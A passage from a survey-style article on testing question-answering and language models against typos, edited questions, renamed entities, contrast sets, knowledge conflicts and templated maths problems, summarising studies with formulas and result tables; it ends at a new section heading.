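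Singh and colleagues turned each clean text and its noisy copy into embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, and measured their cosine similarity, where 100% means that the two point in the same direction. They did not test whether models could answer questions about the texts. With an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity on BEA-19 was 98% after one kind of edit and 91% after five. On JFLEG it fell from 92% to 79%. BERT did about as well. With Llama 3, the similarity fell from 50% to 32% on BEA-19 and never exceeded 11% on JFLEG, so the favourable conclusion does not apply to all the models in the study.

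A high similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated sentences would be. It can also be a bad sign, because some edits deleted words or replaced them with antonyms. A model that represents "the film was good" and "the film was bad" almost identically is overstable. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes changed the meaning.

There was also less noise than 30% suggests. Singh and colleagues discarded any text whose word overlap with the original, measured by the Jaccard coefficient, was below 0.7. This coefficient is the number of different words that the two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. If misspelling changes $k$ of $n$ different words, then

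$$J = \frac{n-k}{n+k} \ge 0.7 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \le 0.18\,n$$

Texts with more than about 18% of their words misspelt were therefore excluded from the comparison. A seven-word question with one misspelling has $J = 6/8 = 0.75$ and would pass, but one with two misspellings has $J = 5/9 = 0.56$ and would be excluded.

Their other experiment is better evidence that a model can recover a writer's intention. They asked GPT-4 to correct the learners' sentences, and three annotators compared its corrections with human ones, preferring GPT-4's in 73% of cases on JFLEG and 68% on BEA-19. The mistakes were real, but correcting a sentence on request is easier than answering a damaged question without being told about the damage.

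Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, measured answers. They tested twelve open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and edited 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. The edit was a typing error, a doubled letter or a missing letter. On MMLU, where the models averaged 59.4% on clean questions, the mean accuracy drops work out as follows:

| Edit | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
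|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Doubling a letter did less than half as much harm as a typing error, probably because it keeps all the original letters in order. With typing errors in half the words, scores fell by between 3.4 points (Gemma 7B) and 10.6 points (Phi-3.5-mini), and model size did not predict robustness. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models do worse because they were trained on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few misspellings. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

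The other datasets are less informative. Noise had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Kodavali and Singh attribute this to the difficulty of the subject. A simpler explanation is that the models had little accuracy to lose, since they averaged only 30% on the clean questions and guessing among four options gives 25%.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with up to ten options per question, two small Gemma models scored much higher with typing errors than without. Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% with typing errors in 10% of the words, and Kodavali and Singh count it among the most robust models. Its clean run very likely had a fault in the prompts or scoring, because 7.4% is below what guessing among ten options would give, and misspelling a question does not add to a model's knowledge. Across the noisy runs, its score fell from 22.2% to 20.8%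 as the errors increased, which is the expected pattern.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, tested typing errors because legal benchmarks use tidy, expert-written questions, while people without a lawyer may send a chatbot hurried and misspelt ones. They added equal proportions of deletions, swaps and neighbouring-key errors to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a set of law school exams, at a rate of one error every four, three or two words. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini all became less accurate overall, though accuracy did not always fall steadily as errors increased, and the models' ranking changed.

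With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a change of rank between similar models may be due to chance. Lou and Shin offer the experiment only as a starting point. Their printed example also seems to contain more noise than the labeled rate of one error every four words. Its first sentence, "Based o the followung context, lease select ll statements taht do nt apply", has errors in six of thirteen words. GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", so it had detected the noise but still had to infer the intended words.

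The three verdicts disagree less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues compared representations of lightly damaged text, while Lou and Shin scored answers to heavily damaged questions. LANTERN tested both light and heavy damage with one measure. Its models lost 1.6 points when 10% of words were damaged, close to the 9% that people damaged when they retyped NoiseQA's questions, and 6.1 points at 50%. Most people would call the models robust at the lower level but not at the higher one. These accuracy tests also leave out the largest models, whose results on typing errors, spacing and padding are discussed below with Brittlebench.

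### Numbers, names and negations

To check whether the noise in LANTERN preserved meaning, Kodavali and Singh compared the word frequencies of the original and edited MMLU-Pro questions and found no significant difference (p = 0.975). This comparison cannot show that any particular question still has the same answer. Changing a single digit in every question would hardly affect word frequencies, but it could make much of the answer key wrong.

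The assumption that a reader can recover the original text fails most clearly for numbers. Readers usually notice a misspelt word because it is no longer a word, but a mistyped number is nearly always another number. If the opening year of the Velden Bridge is mistyped, for example, a reader has no reason to suspect an error.

A rule in nlpaug protects words of fewer than four characters, which covers the "44" in "44 kiwis" but not a four-digit year. Its simulation of scanning errors has a minimum length of one character, so it can change shorter numbers too. A tester can stop the keyboard edit from changing any number by giving it a single pattern for words to skip. Langcheck turns off numeric characters by default.

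Readers may need the passage to recognise a typing error in a name. "Who designed the Belden Bridge?" contains a single neighbouring-key error, and anyone with the passage about the Velden Bridge will understand the question. Without a passage, it may be a valid question about another bridge. Ravichander and colleagues used the passage to repair questions, replacing unfamiliar question words with the most similar words in the passage. On naturally mistyped questions, this raised BERT's F1 by 0.8 points when they applied it to nouns and adjectives, and by 0.4 when they limited it to names. An ordinary spellchecker raised F1 by 1.4 points, about half of what BERT had lost to the typing errors.

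How much a typo affects negation depends on which letters it changes. "Do nt apply" in the legal example is still clear. The same example contains a worse edit that is easy to miss, where swapping letters in two words turns "on demand of Katrina" into "no demand fo Katrina" in a sentence about Dr. Genius valuing a property. A careful reader can still reconstruct the phrase because "no demand" does not fit the grammar of the sentence. Deleting the first letter of "atypical" leaves no such clue, because "typical" fits wherever "atypical" did, and the change may reverse the answer to a multiple-choice question.

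A direct check would be to show people only the noisy item, ask them to write down the original, and score the model on the items they restore correctly. This would exclude items where the answer key may no longer apply because the noise changed a year or removed a negation. It would also exclude some mistakes that real users make, since people mistype years, and a system that receives the wrong year cannot answer the question they meant to ask.

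## Edits that should change the answer or remove it

The tests in this section deliberately change the correct answer to detect overstable models, such as one that ignores the question. Tests that leave the answer unchanged cannot detect these models. A typing error that changes a year can also change the correct answer unintentionally, making the answer key wrong.

In the bridge example, the tester might leave the passage alone and ask "Who designed the Velden Harbour?" The passage mentions no harbour, so "Ada Kessler" is now wrong. The tester only needs to know this to catch a system that still gives the old answer. A stricter test requires the system to give the new correct answer, which someone has to work out. The tests below differ mainly in how this is done.

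### Deleting words from the question

The crudest edit removes words until the question no longer asks anything in particular. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, first measured which words a network relied on, using a method called Integrated Gradients. Let $F$ be the probability of the network's answer, $x$ the real question as a list of word vectors, and $x'$ an empty question. The credit for word $i$ is

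$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method moves gradually from the empty question to the real one and credits each word with the sum of its effects on the answer's probability along the way. The credits add up to the difference between the answer's probability with the real question and its probability with the empty one.

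Mudrakarta and colleagues then listed the words that most often received the highest credit, deleted all other words from every question, and scored the answers against the original answer key. They tested a network that answers questions about pictures and normally gets 61.1% right. When they deleted every word, the network kept 44.3% of that accuracy, so it answered about 27% of the questions correctly from the pictures alone. When they left only the word "color" in the questions that contained it, the network kept more than half of its normal accuracy. A network that answers questions about tables needed five vocabulary items to reach half its normal accuracy. One of the five was a marker showing that the question matches something in the table.

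These figures exaggerate the fault, because the old answer can be a good guess. Someone shown a yellow flower and only the word "color" would sensibly say "yellow". Replacing words gives clearer evidence than deleting them. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood" or "tweet", the picture network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It also answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and gave the same answer when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical".

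The same network was also oversensitive. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the start of each question, which doesn't change the question's meaning, cut its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%. Both kinds of failure occurred because the network gave too little weight to nouns and too much to common words such as "what" and "many".

For SQuAD, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted question words one at a time. They defined the importance of a word as the fall in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

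$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the model's original answer $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the question without word $i$. The procedure removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats as long as the model selects exactly the same span. To find the shortest possible question, it explores up to five sequences of deletions in parallel.

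The questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another passage says where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl. The first word removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". Without it, nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model stayed about 90% confident.

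Crowdworkers who answered 200 of the original questions scored 80.58 F1, and others who saw the shortened versions scored 31.72. The model's score stayed the same by design, because the procedure stops before its answer changes. The finding is that the model needed so few words to give the same answer. Since people still scored 31.72 on the shortened questions, they could make some good guesses from the passage and the remaining words.

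The model's behaviour is also hard to call an error, because it had no correct response to "did". It had to select a span from the passage and could not decline to answer. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the high confidence as the fault. They trained the model further to spread its probability over many answers when it saw a shortened question. The average length at which its answer changed rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same, moving from 77.41 to 78.03.

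### Searching for a different question with the same answer

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) object that it is unclear how a model should respond to unnatural text. Their edits keep the question readable and replace part of what it asks about. They also use SQuAD 2.0 so that the model can decline to answer.

In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, a BERT model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Fort Caroline" in the question was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with 99% probability.

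A program finds such questions by search. It replaces a name in the question with another of the same type, or an ordinary word with another of the same part of speech. The replacements come from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training set, which supplied on average 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per part of speech. The search keeps the five most promising questions at each step, makes up to six successive replacements, and stops when

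$$P(\hat y \mid x') > P(\hat y \mid x)$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's original answer. The new question must make that answer strictly more probable. A model that keeps its answer while its confidence slips from 98% to 95% has also made a mistake, but the search does not count it. In that respect the test is lenient. In another it is severe, because the largest search can try 7,680 questions on the model, and one success is enough.

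With the largest search, replacing names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa. Replacing ordinary words succeeded on up to 95% for BERT. Even a search limited to one replacement and 32 candidates at a time found a suitable name for 34% of the questions. On SQuAD 1.1, where BERT had seen no unanswerable questions in training, the same search succeeded on 70%. Training on unanswerable questions thus halved the failure rate but did not teach BERT to abstain reliably.

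Welbl and colleagues do not write a new gold answer for each question. They assume that a random name from elsewhere in Wikipedia will leave the question unanswerable or at least give it a different answer. To check this, they read 100 successful edits of each kind:

| | Names replaced (%) | Ordinary words replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer is wrong, question is well formed | 84 | 51 |
| Old answer is still correct | 5 | 15 |
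| Question makes no sense | 5 | 24 |
| Question is ungrammatical | 6 | 10 |

Multiplying each success rate by its share of valid edits gives about 46% for names and 48% for ordinary words. The difference between the original rates, 54.7% and 95%, therefore comes almost entirely from invalid edits. Both adjusted figures are rough and probably low, since a question with one invalid edit often had other successful edits that nobody read.

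To remedy this, Welbl and colleagues added altered questions, labelled as having no answer, to BERT's training data. They chose the alterations at random or used the search to find ones that fooled the current model.

| Training | Successful name replacements (%) | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
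| With random alterations | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With searched alterations | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random alterations reduced the failures most. They left the overall score unchanged because a loss of 4.9 points on questions that have an answer was offset by a gain of 4.7 on those that don't. Part of the improvement comes from abstaining more often, a tendency that Tran and colleagues found in their SQuAD 2.0 models.

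Another experiment by Welbl and colleagues suggests that the model also learned to read the question more closely. They trained a smaller BERT on passages that contained only one date, one person or one number that could be the answer, then tested it on passages with several. All the test questions had answers, so abstaining more often could not help. Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers.

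### Inserting "almost" or "didn't"

An edit to the passage can also change the answer, but a program that inserts "almost" into an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph cannot determine which questions are affected. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, solved this by generating their own passages. Their program lists the events of an imaginary football match, then uses templates to turn each event into a sentence. Because the list includes every goal, the program can calculate the new answer by rule.

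In one match report, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scores from 23, so the answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Naomi Daniel. If the report instead says that Daniel "almost curled in" the ball or "was prevented from curling in" it, she didn't score, and the answer becomes Amanda Collins. Other insertions include "couldn't", "didn't succeed in" and "lacked the nerve to". Each adds at most a few words, so a system that looks for the largest number near the word "goal" will still choose Daniel.

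A system trained on Wikipedia might fail on these reports simply because it has never read about football distances. To separate that problem from the effect of "almost", Schlegel and colleagues made three versions of each of 4,200 items. The baseline is the original report, the intervention contains the inserted words, and the control leaves out the affected sentence altogether. The control has the same correct answer as the intervention. If $B$, $I$ and $C$ are the sets of items that the system answers correctly in each version, its score is

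$$\mathrm{DICE} = \frac{|B \cap I \cap C|}{|B \cap C|}$$

Suppose a system answers both the baseline and the control correctly for 50 of 100 items, and answers the intervention correctly for 10 of those 50. Its DICE score is 20%, and the other 50 items do not count. The score does not penalise a system for transferring badly to football, although it is then based on few items.

Schlegel and colleagues tested twelve kinds of model, each trained on four datasets. The models averaged 19%, compared with 5% for choosing a name or number at random. The best score was 40%, from a large ALBERT model (a relative of BERT) trained on DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic. People answered 87% of 100 altered reports correctly. When a model failed only on the intervention, it gave the baseline answer 82% of the time, so it usually responded as if the new words were not there.

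Models could learn the difference, at least in part, when trained on it. A small BERT trained on 12,000 original and 12,000 altered reports reached 98%, though some of that success came from regularities in the templates, since versions trained with the question or the passage masked also beat random guessing. The ordinary training sets, however, almost never required models to learn the effect of words like "almost". Schlegel and colleagues found such adverbs in 5 to 22% of the training passages, but when they examined 647 questions whose answers appeared near one of these adverbs, the adverb affected the answer in only one case.

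### Contrast sets written by experts

Templates make the new answer certain but restrict the test to one kind of text. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, mostly the people who had built the dataset, edit real test items and write the new answers by hand. Gardner and colleagues argue that a program able to edit an item so that its answer changes would usually have to be able to do the task already.

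A contrast set is a group of such edits around one original item $x$. Formally, it is a sample from

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

where $d$ is a distance and $y'$ is the correct answer to $x'$. This is the same neighbourhood as in the bounded-perturbation assumption, but here people look up the answer for each $x'$ instead of presuming that it equals $y$. Gardner and colleagues do not calculate $d$ either. The experts judge which edits are small.

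For DROP, the experts replaced words such as "shortest" with "longest", changed the dates or order of events, and added steps to the reasoning. They did not check their edits against a model, since this would have fitted the set to one model's weaknesses. Most items took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, five of which consist of questions about a text. The tested systems were at or near the best available:

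| Dataset | Original test | Edited items | Whole set correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (arithmetic and ordering) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (who a pronoun refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (applying a cause to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO (duration and frequency) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The first two columns are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and accuracy for BoolQ. The last column, called consistency, counts a set only if the system answers the original and all its edits correctly.

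For ROPES, where each set contains one edit, consistency shows that a system that answered the original correctly was little more likely to answer the edit correctly. If the edited items resemble the rest of the test, the system answered the edit correctly for about 37% of the originals it got right (17.6 out of 47.7), compared with 32.5% of all edited items. Consistency is harder to compare across datasets, because BoolQ has nearly five edits per set and a larger set gives a system more chances to fail.

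Edited items could also be harder than the originals. Researchers who had not written the edits tested themselves on two of the five datasets, and scored 3.0 points lower on the edited items in ROPES and 6.8 lower in Quoref. The system lost 15.1 points on Quoref, so extra difficulty may explain nearly half of that drop. Gardner and colleagues report no human comparison for DROP, where the system's score fell most. There, the system did better on items with added reasoning steps (67.5 F1) than on items with reordered events (47.3), although added steps seem the more obvious source of difficulty.

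### Changing the method, or leaving a chatbot without an answer

Large language models may have seen the original item and its solution in training, so an edit has to do more than make the memorised answer wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) edits mathematics problems so that the solver needs a different method. In an invented example, four people can sit in a row of four chairs in 24 ways ($4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$). Changing four to six changes the answer to 720 but not the method. Seating the six people at a round table, where rotating everyone counts as no change, requires a different method and gives 120 ways.

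A model that has learned the method for rows will answer 720 for the round table. A test that counted only repeats of the original answer, 24, would miss this error, even though the model ignored the words that mattered. Someone therefore has to solve each edited problem to provide a new gold answer. The next section covers substitutions whose new answer follows mechanically from the old solution.

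When an edit removes the answer, scoring is the harder part. Welbl's BERT could choose a "no answer" label, but a chatbot abstains in its own words. If asked for Robert Oppenheimer's new name, it could correctly reply that the passage doesn't give one, or that it was a fort the Spanish renamed. If the second reply also included the fort's new name, "San Mateo", a scorer that checks only for that name would mark it wrong.

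A chatbot may also be able to answer without the passage. Deleting the designer's name from a passage about a famous bridge makes the question of who designed it unanswerable for a system limited to the passage, but not for a model that learned the name in training. The model's original answer is still correct unless the instructions restrict it to the passage. Testers also have to report a model's accuracy on the original questions, because a model that always abstains would score perfectly on a set made up entirely of unanswerable edits. Without that check, the loss of 4.9 points on BERT's answerable questions would have gone unnoticed.

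### Whether resisting small edits makes a model miss meaningful ones

A model can fail by wrongly changing its answer or by wrongly keeping it, and training against one failure may encourage the other. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue this in terms of the distance between inputs in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call a distance aligned with the task if every input with the same true label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input with a different label. Pixel distances are not aligned, because adding faint noise across a whole photograph can change it as much, by that measure, as replacing the bird in it with a pineapple.

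Suppose the nearest input with a different label, $x_2$, lies at distance $\varepsilon^*$ from $x$. Because the distance is misaligned, some input $x_1$ with the same label as $x$ lies farther away. A model trained to keep its answer only within a radius of $\varepsilon^*$ or less may wrongly change it at $x_1$. A radius large enough to cover $x_1$ also covers $x_2$, where the model learns to keep an answer that is wrong, so no radius avoids both errors. An aligned distance is hard to find, because it would let anyone solve the task by giving each new input the label of its nearest known example.

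Tramèr and colleagues extended Jacobsen and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. They tested a network with a mathematical proof that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network agreed with human readers on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed an unchanged answer for digits that people now read differently. In another experiment, networks trained to resist larger perturbations agreed with people less often on altered digits. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but the networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

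The argument shows that no single radius works under a bad distance measure. A model that makes neither error may still be possible, and people reading digits come close to that. The conflict arises because the simplified task used in training differs from the real one.

Text is misaligned in the same way, since adding "never" to the sentence about Ada Kessler is a smaller edit than rewriting it. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether this misalignment leads to the conflict. Their models judged pairs of sentences rather than answering questions. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. One attack replaces words with synonyms and succeeds if the model changes its answer, while the other replaces one word with its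 antonym and succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

The main defence, SAFER, randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms throughout training. A2T is a more conventional defence that trains on attacks against synonyms. Lower figures are better:

| BERT trained with | MNLI, synonym attack (%) | MNLI, antonym attack (%) | QQP, synonym attack (%) | QQP, antonym attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
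| Ordinary training | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| Both synonyms and antonyms | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER showed the predicted conflict on both tasks, and RoBERTa followed the same pattern. But the rise in antonym failures was modest, at about 6 points, compared with a fall of 16 to 26 points in synonym failures. The conflict is also not universal, since A2T reduced BERT's failures of both kinds. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, they found a conflict on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

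Faulty synonyms may account for some of the conflict. SAFER took its synonyms from near neighbours in GloVe, the same source that gave AddSent "NBC" as a replacement for "ABC". Chen and colleagues used only close neighbours, but they acknowledge that a replacement can still change the meaning, as when "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition". Every such replacement teaches the model to ignore a difference that matters. This is another example of Tramèr's misaligned distance, but better synonyms would reduce it. The antonym rates also include some items where the model was right to keep its answer, because an antonym does not always affect the relation between two sentences.

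The last row of the table comes from training that treats the two edits differently. A model represents each sentence pair as a point in space. If $d$ is the distance from the original $x$ to its synonym version $x_f$ or its antonym version $x_o$, the training adds a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big)$$

which disappears only when the antonym version is farther away than the synonym version by at least a margin $m$. The model thus learns a distance closer to an aligned one. Both failure rates fell below those of ordinary training, although SAFER still resisted synonyms better.

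Welbl's results are the closest evidence from question answering itself, and they suggest there is no conflict. Training on random alterations taught BERT to notice changed names and also raised its F1 on AddSent from 66.0 to 70.3, although the correct answer to an AddSent item never changes. The two tests overlap more than synonym and antonym attacks do, since an AddSent distractor also differs from the question by a few names and adjectives. Learning to distinguish Fort Caroline from Robert Oppenheimer should therefore help a model distinguish ABC from NBC. Neither figure measures whether the same training would make BERT more sensitive to harmless rewording.

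## Replacing names, numbers and answer options

Contrast sets need an expert to write each new answer, but a program can write it when an edit changes the correct answer by a fixed rule.

Write $t$ for the edit to the input and $t'$ for the matching edit to the answer. These tests assume that

$$y' = t'(y), \quad \text{so a correct model has } f(t(x)) = t'(y)$$

Label-preserving tests are the special case in which $t'$ changes nothing. The table applies the rule to three edits. The sum is the kiwi problem without its irrelevant clause. Oliver picks $a$ kiwis on Friday, $b$ on Saturday and $2a$ on Sunday, which makes $3a + b$ in all.

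| Edit to the input, $t$ | Matching edit to the answer, $t'$ | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "Ada Kessler" with "Tomas Brandt" throughout the bridge passage | Make the same replacement | Ada Kessler | Tomas Brandt |
| Raise Friday's kiwis from 44 to 50 | Add 3 for each extra kiwi | 190 | 208 |
| Swap options A and B | Swap the letters A and B | A | B |

A tester can check without an answer key that the model's own answer changes as it should, that is, that $f(t(x)) = t'(f(x))$. The flip rate for rotated options measures how often this check fails.

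All three rules have exceptions. If the passage later mentions "Miss Kessler", a program that looks only for the full name will miss it, and the passage will then name two different designers for the bridge. If Oliver gives away half his fruit, some replacement numbers would have him give away a fraction of a kiwi. An option that reads "Both A and B" changes its meaning when options A and B move.

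### Renaming people and places

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, tested extractive systems on questions whose answer is a person, organisation or place. Their program finds the name in the answer, identifies the replaceable parts (a male first name, a surname, a city), picks a substitute of the same kind, and puts it into the passage, the question and the gold answer.

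The substitute names came from answers to other questions in the same test set, databases of real names, and random letters. The table gives BERT's exact-match score, averaged over five random draws of names. BERT was trained separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Original names | Names from other answers | Names from databases | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
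| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

The large drops are all in SearchQA and TriviaQA, whose makers paired each question with web text only because the text contained the answer, so the text may not contain evidence that the answer is right. Yan and colleagues think that models trained on such data learn shortcuts, such as choosing "Jack Higgins" whenever the question asks for an author and his name appears in the text.

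The same fault affects the test items, however. If the passage never says that Jack Higgins writes books, a reader can still pick him from outside knowledge, but has no reason to pick "Ashvith Lopez" in his place. Part of the drop therefore comes from unanswerable questions. Because each model was tested on the dataset it was trained on, the results cannot separate the two causes.

Errors by the renaming program probably matter less. In a manual check on TriviaQA, the replacement step worked for 26 of 30 people's names and 29 of 30 names of every other type. But renaming people with the same program lowered BERT's score by only 1.1 points on SQuAD, compared with 19.0 on TriviaQA.

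Names taken from other answers are still familiar to the model, so scores drop mostly because the model can no longer use what it had learned about the original person or place. On TriviaQA, these replacements lowered the scores of RoBERTa and SpanBERT by 10.8 points each. Using random letters instead lowered RoBERTa's score by a further 32.2 points but SpanBERT's by only 16.4, perhaps because SpanBERT is trained to predict whole hidden phrases. Part of what looks like poor reading is therefore a failure to recognise that an odd string is a name.

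Renaming places lowered scores the most, with a loss of 36.3 points for BERT on TriviaQA. Yan and colleagues point out that the training set has only 12,000 place names, compared with 54,000 names of people. Renaming a city also leaves the details around it unchanged, so a passage that places Sonsonate on the Seine is stranger than one that gives a novelist a new surname.

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, put African names into SQuAD and found that people's names were especially difficult for models. Large models performed comparatively well in their tests, whereas Yan and colleagues saw similar drops in large and small models on TriviaQA.

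### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, deliberately contradict what the model knows, which Yan and colleagues tried to avoid. They replace the answer in the passage and leave the question unchanged. In one example, the passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the question is whom the US fought in the First World War. A model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan", while one that relies on its training will answer "Germany".

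Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of old answers it gives after the edit and $p_s$ the share of substituted ones, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio leaves out answers that are neither the old one nor the new one. A model that gives the old answer to 10 of 100 questions, the new answer to 30 and some other answer to 60 has a ratio of only 25%, although it got 70 questions wrong.

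This matters because models often gave an answer that was neither the substituted one nor the old one. The main model was T5, a text generator from Google, trained on Natural Questions (queries that people typed into a search engine). It gave the substituted answer for at most slightly more than half of the items, and the old answer for up to 20%. When trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it repeated the old answer up to 75% of the time.

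Some of the remaining answers were correct but worded differently, while others had no apparent source. For example, when a passage was edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

Larger models relied more on memory. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio also depended on the training passages. T5 had learned from passages that a search program retrieved, and some did not contain the answer, so it could often get a training question right only from memory. Training on passages that always contained the answer brought the ratio close to zero.

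Adding substituted passages to the training data also lowered the ratio, from 27.1% to 1.9% on development questions whose answers appeared in training. On unedited questions with new answers, exact match rose from 32.9 to 40.0, so the model had become better at finding answers in passages, not just more likely to rely on them.

Human graders found the expected answer in 82% of the edited passages, compared with 91% of the originals, so bad edits account for some of the failures. A harder problem is that Germany is still the true answer. The rule $t'$ changes the expected answer from "Germany" to "Taiwan", which is correct only if the task is to report what the passage says. Someone who asks a chatbot about the war would want to know that the passage is wrong.

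Longpre and colleagues accept that a model can have good reason to distrust the text. Some of their own substitutions were absurd, such as one that had the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven. When a name or other text replaced a number or date in a training passage, T5 kept its old answer at least 83% of the time, which is hard to call a failure to read the passage.

Later benchmarks often use conflicts that already exist. *Who's Who* (2024) takes Wikipedia articles about different people or things with the same name, so a question about an occupation or a date of birth has several correct answers. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) pairs queries with their top ten Google results, and human annotators label how the results disagree. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines conflicts between text and a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links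 between things.

These datasets avoid implausible passages, such as one in which America fights Taiwan, but they also test a different kind of conflict. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) repeats a distinction from earlier surveys between conflicts of context with memory, conflicts of one context with another, and conflicts within the model's memory. Search results that disagree are conflicts of one context with another. If a model's answer agrees with one web page and not another, the model may have used the evidence in both pages or simply picked the answer that matched its memory. To tell which, a tester has to find out what the model answers without any page, then supply evidence against that answer.

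### GSM-Symbolic and its templates

In arithmetic word problems, the passage and the question are the same text, and a formula gives the new answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates. In one problem, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and, by subtraction, 14 bouncy balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables, specifies the values each can take, and adds conditions such as divisibility so that the answer is a whole number.

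A program checked that the original numbers met the conditions and produced the original answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten samples from every template and reviewed again any question that fewer than two models had solved. They generated 50 versions from each template, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems each.

| Model | 100 original problems (%) | Mean over 50 new sets (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
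|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 |

Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best of the 50 sets than on its worst. Changing only the names left scores near the original, while changing the numbers lowered them and made them vary more. Mirzadeh and colleagues regard both the variation and the drop as further evidence of pattern matching, and suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

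### The statistical objections

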